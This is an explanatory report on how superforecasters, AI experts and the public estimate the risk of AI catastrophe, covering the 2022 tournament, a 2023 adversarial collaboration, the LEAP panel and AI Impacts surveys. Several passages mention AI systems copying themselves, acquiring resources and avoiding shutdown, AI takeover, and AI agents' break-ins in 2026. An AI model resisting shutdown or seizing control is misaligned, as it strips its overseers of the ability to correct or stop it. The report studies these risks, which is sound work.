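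Karger and colleagues think the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less puzzling if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when no result could prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. They may have made this error because they mostly talk to people who share their views, but it could also come from the common tendency to assume that others think as we do. Neither finding shows that the worried participants were wrong, and superforecasters can look for confirming evidence too.

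The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar also warns against treating skill at predicting others' forecasts as a sign of better judgment. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together at length. That would make them easy for each other to predict whether or not they are right about AI.

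### Criticisms of the experts and of the debate

Critics had two main complaints about the participants. Experts dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters (51% against 19%), and the experts who joined were probably unusual to begin with. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that people willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are likely to be more open to strange ideas than most others in their field. Many of the experts also had ties to the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

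An appendix to the institute's report warns that the experts who signed up were not representative of the experts in each field. Their selection matters a great deal for the level of the experts' forecasts, since a different 30 people might have given a much lower median than 12%. It matters less for whether the debate changed people's forecasts, because the organisers could compare each participant's later forecasts with their earlier ones. Dropout could distort even that comparison if the people who left were easier to persuade than those who stayed. The participant who had suggested dropout as a cause of the disagreement later said that it had contributed, but less than other causes, including biases on both sides.

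Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raised a different objection, that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a clever person to absorb them. Other critics suspected that the experts had spent too much time among people who agreed with them. If either objection was right, more and better contact should have brought the groups' estimates closer, and the institute designed its next project partly to test this.

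### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 participants for one that ran in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. All eleven had taken part in the XPT and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

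The participants worked on the project for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views.

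The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Highest answer before | Highest answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
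| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 3% | 2% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9. It shrank by only 8% in log odds, because the concerned group's odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. The sceptics didn't move in any clear direction, and their median rose while their mean fell. Five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, four lowered theirs, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

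In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Little of this change came from the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now looked more likely. This person mentioned a public statement by most of the leading figures in the field, probably the May 2023 statement on extinction. Another went from 21% to 18% because the European Union and the United States now seemed fairly likely to pass useful regulation. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

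Events after GPT-4's release made some of the most worried people less worried about AI, while many other people became more worried. These participants were responding to information about society's reaction to AI. The same statement could have raised a newspaper reader's estimate, because it revealed how many experts were alarmed, and lowered the estimate of a safety researcher who already knew that but had doubted that anyone would listen. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, before the first forecasts, so the before-and-after comparison can't show how participants reacted to the model itself.

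Rosenberg and colleagues regard the project as moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagree because they misunderstand each other. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the organisers picked participants who disagreed strongly, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary superforecaster or a less committed expert would respond to the same eight-week project.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project also objected to the definition of catastrophe. It excluded many of the futures he feared, in which AI systems would take control while the economy grew rapidly and plenty of humans survived. He thought the definition captured perhaps a quarter of the danger from an AI takeover. The researchers replied that they had struggled to define a permanent loss of control precisely enough for a forecasting question, and that their advisers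 on the concerned side had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. They had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so this less extreme definition narrowed the disagreement, but most of it remained.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts and four into questions that participants studied in more depth.

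The authors measured how good a crux was by calculating how much its answer would change a forecast on average, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. In their example, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.37% and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two results average her present 1%. At least half the participants in each group had a crux about as informative as this or better. A sceptic who got the alarming answer would still give a much lower estimate than the concerned group.

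One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group would be reassured if years went by without one. The AI agents' break-ins of summer 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than any test score is, and it would be useful to know how the eleven sceptics interpreted them.

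On most other questions, the two sides wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither AI's near-term economic effects nor progress in many of its abilities was a strong crux.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists this agreement next to the XPT's extinction forecasts, but it comes from these 22 people rather than the larger tournament. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would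 cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being, against 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics expected AI to take far longer to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 against 2045 for the concerned group.

The disagreement reflected different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after more intelligent humans arrived. No result due by 2030 will settle which starting point is better, which may be why the best cruxes closed so little of the gap between the two groups.

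One crux that bears directly on herding was whether a group's own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030, and it was highly informative for every group. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may defer to their peers to fit in or, more likely, may reason that if people they trust have changed their minds, important new information must have come out. Even in the second case, the group could count one piece of evidence many times. Manski's reflection problem applies here too, so these answers don't prove that anyone would copy their peers. A participant who expected the same news to reach her directly would also expect her estimate to rise whenever theirs did.

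### How the 2022 forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these overall, but their accuracy differed on the questions about AI progress. For those questions, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
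|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold at the olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so someone who underestimated those advances would have got every question wrong for a single reason.

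Both groups instead expected too much progress on climate technology, and experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters' assumption that the world changes slowly therefore worked badly on AI and comparatively well on climate technology. A rule that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend both did better than the individual forecasters.

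The more accurate participants did not share a view about long-run risk that could help outsiders decide whom to trust. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks for 2100 were all close to zero. This is weak evidence either way, since most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and three years is short compared with the decades to 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

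### Why surprise need not mean more worry

Superforecasters were more surprised by AI progress, so shared evidence should normally have raised their risk estimates further than the experts'. The most that an event can move someone is easiest to see with Bayes' rule in probabilities instead of odds:

new estimate = old estimate × (chance of the event if a catastrophe is coming ÷ overall chance of the event)

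Because the probability in the numerator can't exceed 100%, an event that someone thought 50% likely can at most double their estimate of catastrophe, while one they thought 10% likely can multiply it by up to ten. The olympiad result can multiply the estimate by at most about 43 for someone who gave it a 2.3% chance, and about 12 for someone who gave it 8.6%.

How much people should change their estimates of catastrophe depends on how they think the event relates to catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster and an expert agree that, in a world heading for catastrophe, an AI had a 20% chance of reaching gold standard by July 2025. The superforecaster should multiply her estimate of catastrophe by 8.7, from 2.13% to 18.5%, while the expert should multiply his by 2.3, from 12% to 27.9%. This narrows the gap between them.

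Suppose instead that the superforecaster thinks success at the olympiad has nothing to do with whether AI ends in catastrophe, so she gave it a 2.3% chance either way. The multiplier is then 1, and her estimate of the risk stays at 2.13%, however much the success surprises her.

That position isn't necessarily a refusal to learn. Someone who doubts extinction mainly because people in remote places would be hard to kill has learned nothing about that difficulty from a mathematics competition. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected AI to outperform humans at most mental work by 2100, and most measures of AI's abilities were not strong cruxes for them. Faster progress can also lead people to expect governments to respond earlier, and that expectation lowered some of the concerned participants' estimates. But a superforecaster who had doubted the risk because advanced AI seemed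 a long way off should have become more worried, unless they had a good reason not to.

In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with their original forecasts, which gives some idea of how much the timing of AI mattered to the participants.

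| Group | AI extinction by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 4.5 |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 3.1 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate by a larger factor than the experts', as one would expect if the superforecasters had thought early AGI less likely. A forecaster who gave both of the superforecasters' answers could have thought AGI by 2070 at most 22.5% likely, because 1% of any higher probability would exceed 0.225%. For the experts' answers, the limit is 33%. These limits are rough, since each median may come from a different person and the follow-up question defined extinction less precisely. Even with AGI assumed, the experts' odds of extinction remained more than six times the superforecasters'. Learning that AGI will arrive by 2070 should also change a forecast much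 more than a mathematics olympiad result would, so it would be reasonable for the superforecasters' odds to rise by a factor of less than 4.5 in response to what happened by 2025.

Whether their estimates rose is unknown. Nobody appears to have published a second round of the XPT's AI risk questions with the same participants. The closest substitute is the 2023 collaboration, for which eleven of them gave new estimates a few months after ChatGPT's release. All eleven had put the risk of extinction below 1% in 2022, but at least one answered 3% in the new round. That person may have become more worried, or may have answered higher because the new question also counted a permanent collapse. Later figures for superforecasters come from a separate panel, which the institute set up to track forecasts about AI over time.

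## A panel that asks three groups the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, the institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the American public five or six questions about AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years. It has asked one question about AI's effects twice, nine months apart, and it asked about catastrophe in May and June 2026.

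### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the kind of experts whom governments consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It therefore drew up lists of about 4,000 names: highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study technology, and research staff at think tanks. By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy.

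The institute recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of people with outstanding forecasting records. It invited 67, and 60 took part. Most of the public group had worked hard on the institute's earlier online studies. The institute weights their answers to match the American population by age, income, education, party and other traits, but people willing to fill in long surveys about AI may still differ from other Americans.

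| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the first three surveys | 339 | 60 | about 1,400 |
| Pay per survey | $167 | $83 | $8 |
| Median time spent on a survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |

Participants can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations.

LEAP doesn't separate AI safety researchers from its other experts. The closest thing to a count of them is a label the institute gave to experts who have ties to effective altruism or whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. The label fits 28% of the experts who answered the first survey but only 14% of those invited, so people already concerned about AI were probably more likely to join. When Murphy and colleagues gave these experts less weight, the overall results hardly changed. That reassurance is limited because the first three surveys covered AI's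 progress and adoption, and safety researchers differ more from other experts in their views on danger. Staff of the leading AI companies were under-represented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of invitees.

LEAP is still the cleanest comparison of the three groups available. The estimates compared so far came from surveys that asked about different events, in different words and often in different years. In LEAP, everyone reads the same question and background information within the same three weeks or so, so neither wording nor news that arrived between surveys can explain a disagreement between superforecasters and experts. LEAP also surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can tell whether a group's estimate moved because people changed their minds or because the group's membership changed. Effort still varies, however, and the typical superforecaster spends three times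 as long on a survey as the typical member of the public.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Participants split 100% probability among the levels from 5 up. Someone who puts 30% on level 7, 50% on level 8 and 20% on level 9 has an expected level of 7.9.

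The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's average expected level among people who answered both times, and subtracting these averages gives the gaps between the groups.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
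| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between superforecasters and public | 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.32 |
| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

Estimates rose in all three groups. In 2025 the superforecasters were about halfway between the public and the experts. By spring 2026 they were close to the experts, with that gap halved and their gap with the public doubled.

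Much of the rise came from people who stopped expecting AI to be a fairly ordinary technology. The level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest had been "technology of the decade", chosen by 38%, but in 2026 it was "technology of the century", chosen by 43%. Among experts, the share who rated "technology of the century" likeliest rose from 38% to 53%. The average probability of level 9 or 10, the top of the scale, changed less, from 32% in 2025 to 35% in 2026 across all the experts who answered each survey.

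Individual answers changed far more than the averages did. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, a difference of about eleven people.

The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that killed most people would both belong near the top. Superforecasters raised their forecast of AI's impact the most, and they were also the most optimistic about it. In the same 2026 survey, 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The change shows that superforecasters now take AI more seriously as a technology, but not whether they think it is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

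### Why superforecasters moved further than experts

Superforecasters had more reason to be surprised by AI's progress. In the first three surveys, they expected less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues could compare, and more in only 4%. For example, the median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert said 20%. Superforecasters had also been less accurate than experts about AI in the 2022 tournament. If both groups saw the same rapid progress, superforecasters should have changed their forecasts more and the gap should have narrowed, as it did.

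The public's answers are harder to fit into this account. The public started lowest and had expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts, so it should have been the most surprised group, yet its answers barely moved. Surprise can explain all three groups' answers only if the public saw much less of the evidence, and one result from the 2026 survey suggests that it did. The institute told everyone that the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a human expert 1.5 hours, and asked what that figure would be by the end of the year. Given this information, the groups gave similar medians: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. (A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.) But the public still expected AI to take much longer to reach eight-hour tasks, so not knowing the latest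 result can't fully explain why the public differed.

Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation. Any single answer is partly chance, so a person who gives an unusually low one will probably give a higher one next time. The same isn't true of a whole group unless its members were picked for their low answers, and the institute picked superforecasters for their records. If two people both believe 7.5, and one says 7.0 and the other 8.0, they may swap places in the next survey, but their average will stay the same. Regression to the mean would also have raised the lowest group most, and that was the public, not the superforecasters. It probably explains many of the individual jumps, which went in both directions.

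The difference between the experts' and superforecasters' average changes could also be due to chance. Since 74% of the 264 people stayed within one level of their first answer, the standard deviation of their changes was probably about 0.9. At most about 60 were superforecasters. With groups of that size, a difference of 0.19 between the average changes would appear by chance about one time in seven, assuming both groups' answers were equally variable. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise within each group or the widening gap between superforecasters and the public.

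The superforecasters may have copied the experts. The institute published the first results in November 2025, between the two surveys, and participants could compare their own forecasts with other people's. The superforecasters' average in the second survey was 7.89, almost the same as the experts' 7.86 in the first, which is roughly what we would expect if they had adopted the experts' published answers.

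Other answers from spring 2026 are evidence against the groups copying one another. On questions new to the panel, where superforecasters had no earlier expert answers to copy, they often expected faster progress than experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. For artificial general intelligence, the median dates were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming that it arrives this century. A group merely catching up with the experts should not have overtaken them. The experts' average also rose, although the other two groups' published answers were lower than theirs.

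The best explanation for why superforecasters raised their estimates is that AI's progress surprised them, and luck may have made the increase larger. They may also have copied earlier results on the repeated question, or followed each other. The institute could test whether participants copy earlier results by showing those results to a random half of them before it next repeats a question.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

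Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about the risk of an AI catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, almost the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. Participants gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians for both scenarios, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their medians with no scenario assumed.

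| Median expert's estimate of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither publication gives a median for superforecasters or the public on this question, so the three groups can be compared only on a smaller kind of disaster, described below.

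Experts who explained their answers mostly agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would grow large enough to count, which meant killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

These estimates look low next to those from the 2022 tournament. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while LEAP's experts put it at 5%, which is lower by a factor of 2.6 in odds. But the two groups were made up of different people. The tournament's figure came from 30 AI specialists, many of them close to effective altruism. LEAP's comes from a much larger group that includes economists and think-tank staff, and the institute's usual weighting reduces the share with ties to effective altruism to about 12%. The two figures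 don't show whether any expert became less worried after 2022, or whether the original 30 would now give a figure above or below 12%. The comparison does show how much the choice of experts matters, since the broader group's estimate was still lower than the narrower group's after nearly four years of fast progress in AI.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can explain some of the 2022 disagreement between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, but probably not all of it. In the follow-up survey to the tournament, the experts' odds of extinction stayed far above the superforecasters' even when both groups assumed the same early date for artificial general intelligence. LEAP's experts gave 2% for slow progress, about the same as the tournament's superforecasters (2.13%), and 10% for rapid progress, close to the tournament's AI experts. These matches could mean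 that the two groups in 2022 agreed about the danger and differed only in the speed they expected, but given the follow-up results, they are probably a coincidence.

The scenarios are more useful for judging future changes in the experts' estimates. An expert who gave the median answers and then became certain that progress will be rapid should raise their estimate from 5% to 10%, an increase of 0.75 in log odds. If the panel's median later reached 20%, news about the speed of AI would not be enough to explain the rise. The experts would also have had to learn something about how dangerous advanced AI is, or start following each other.

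Even people who work with the panel disagree about how much to rely on these percentages. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and a co-author argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses with no tested method behind them, and that precise numbers make them look more solid than they are. The institute can pay people for accuracy on questions about next year, but not on questions about 2100. Narayanan's objection applies more strongly to the level of the estimates than to changes in them.

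### A smaller disaster

The institute does report all three groups' answers for one kind of harm, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by the end of 2050 was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The superforecasters' odds were 1.4 times the experts', and the experts' were three times the public's.

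This reverses the usual order, since in 2022 superforecasters gave much lower estimates for catastrophe than experts did. The two results are compatible because the events differ so much in size. A catastrophe would have to kill more than 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as the smaller event requires. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Someone can expect an AI error to black out a region and cause 50 deaths without believing that anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

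If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought it had an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. The survey closed before the AI agents' break-ins of summer 2026, so these answers could be a baseline if the institute repeats the question.

The public can appear to be the most or the least worried group, depending on the form of the question. LEAP, which asks for a number and a written explanation, got 35% from the public. When YouGov offered a choice of words instead, most Americans called it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

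### The dispute over an early question

The survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of how AI had progressed. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it described the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, which the survey had not asked for. Its announcement said that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030, and gave 28% for slow progress.

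A forecast of how many people will say something is different from the probability that it is true. Two experts could both answer 23% for rapid progress while holding different beliefs. The first is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The second thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will, so on average she expects 23% of the panel to choose it. Their survey answers don't show that the first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

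Readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, and the pseudonymous writer titotal published a full account of the error. The institute revised both the report and the post.

The mistake also affects the comparison between groups. On this question the public's average answer for rapid progress was 26%, higher than the experts' 23%, although the public expected slower progress on most other questions. Read as probabilities, these answers suggest that the public expected faster progress than the experts did, but they could equally mean that the public expected more panelists to be impressed by AI. The spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence avoids this problem because respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panel's members will agree that it exists. The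 median answer of 80% is therefore a real probability, though strictly it is about the panel's verdict.

The catastrophe forecasts don't depend on the disputed question, because participants were told to assume slow or rapid progress. Weighting these forecasts by the 28% and 23% from the first survey would be a poor way to calculate an overall risk. It is also unnecessary, because the experts estimated the risk without assuming a scenario, at 5% by 2100.

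## Repeated surveys of machine learning researchers

LEAP has asked its experts about catastrophe only once, so it can't yet show whether their estimates are rising. The longest record of such estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which asked ML researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% in December 2024. Other answers from the same surveys suggest that the researchers' views changed much less than this doubling implies.

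### How AI Impacts runs the survey

In each round AI Impacts emails researchers who recently published at leading ML venues.

| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2017 |
| Summer 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | August 2022 |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | January 2024 |
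| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% | September 2026 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round. Portfolio reports that the project emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The number of venues tripled between 2022 and 2023, but the venues stayed the same in the next round, so a change in venues can't explain the doubling of the median.

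### The questions and the answers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked about extinction only indirectly. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would one day exist and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to only 80% because each median was taken separately, and the respondent who gave the median answer for one outcome usually didn't give it for the others.

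AI Impacts kept that question and in 2022 added two about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause this. In the other, they estimate how likely it is to result from human inability to control advanced AI systems. A third version, added in 2023, limits the general question to the next 100 years. Each respondent in 2023 saw one of the three, with about half seeing the general version and about a quarter seeing each of the others.

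The table gives the median risk estimates and, in the last row, the year by which researchers thought HLMI would be 50% likely. A dash means that AI Impacts didn't ask the question that year or that Portfolio's report on the latest round doesn't give the answer.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% | — |
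| Extinction or disempowerment, general wording | — | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | — | 10% | 10% | — |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | — | — | 5% | — |
| HLMI 50% likely | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

The HLMI dates take more calculation than the risk medians. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents name the years by which HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and others give the probability that it will exist by certain years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The same account gives 2060 instead of 2059 as the date from the 2022 survey, so the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is twelve or thirteen years, depending on the source.

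These dates depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. The last of these is 56 years after the HLMI date from the same survey, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. But both dates moved earlier with each new survey, and much further between the first two surveys than between the last two, so the direction of the change is more believable than any of the dates.

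### Why expected dates moved before the risk median

The HLMI date moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve in the next fourteen months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The general risk median stayed at 5% over both periods, then doubled in the following period, when the HLMI date moved by only five years.

Some of this mismatch comes from how AI Impacts summarises the answers. An average of hundreds of curves shifts a little whenever anyone changes their answer, but so many people answer exactly 5% that the median can stay the same even if quite a few of them become more or less worried.

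Although the median didn't change, answers to the question about HLMI's long-run effect, which AI Impacts asked in both years, suggest that respondents were less worried after ChatGPT's release than before it. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that 48% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI, while 25% put it at zero. Grace and colleagues found that the share giving at least 10% had fallen to 38% in 2023. Sampling error can't account for a drop of ten percentage points in surveys of this size. The addition of new venues probably can't either, since respondents from the original two gave similar answers to those from the new ones. Either researchers became less worried between the surveys, or the less worried ones became more willing to respond.

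Researchers could reasonably have expected HLMI sooner without expecting a worse outcome. The general wording has no deadline, and the version with a 100-year limit includes both 2047 and 2059, so someone who thinks HLMI carries a 5% risk whenever it arrives should say 5% whichever of those dates she expects. Her answer should rise only if she thinks a shorter wait leaves too little time to make AI safe. It might fall if she sees governments starting to pay attention, as happened with some of the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. A chatbot that writes good essays is also better evidence of how fast AI is progressing than of whether people will keep control of it.

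### How far the estimate rose after 2023

Moving from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by 2.1, an increase of 0.75 in log odds. If every researcher's odds had risen by that factor, the mean and the share of high answers would also have risen sharply, but they rose only slightly.

A rise in the median doesn't show whether researchers' estimates moved together. For example, nine hypothetical researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 70%, which gives nearly the same median and mean as the 2023 survey. The median doubles if all nine multiply their odds by 2.1, but it also doubles if one person goes from 5% to 10% and the other eight don't change their answers.

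| | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine invented researchers | 5% | 16.4% | 44% |
| After one of them goes from 5% to 10% | 10% | 17.0% | 56% |
| After all nine multiply their odds by 2.1 | 10% | 24.0% | 67% |
| ML researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 44–48% |
| ML researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 51% |

The real medians and means come from the general wording. The real shares combine all three wordings, because Portfolio gives the 2024 share only in that form. The combined share for 2023 has to be calculated from the shares Grace and colleagues reported for each wording, which ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The highest must belong to the question about losing control, the only one with a median of 10%. At least one of the other two shares was 41.2%, and neither can have been above 50%, because the medians for those questions were 5%. Weighting the three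 shares by the number of people who answered each question gives a combined share of between 44% and 48%.

The share of researchers who gave an answer of 10% or more rose by three to seven percentage points between 2023 and December 2024. The typical sampling error for that difference is about 1.6 points, so a seven-point rise would clearly be more than chance, but a three-point rise might not be. The mean on the general wording rose by 2.1 points, roughly twice its typical sampling error. With all wordings combined, the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

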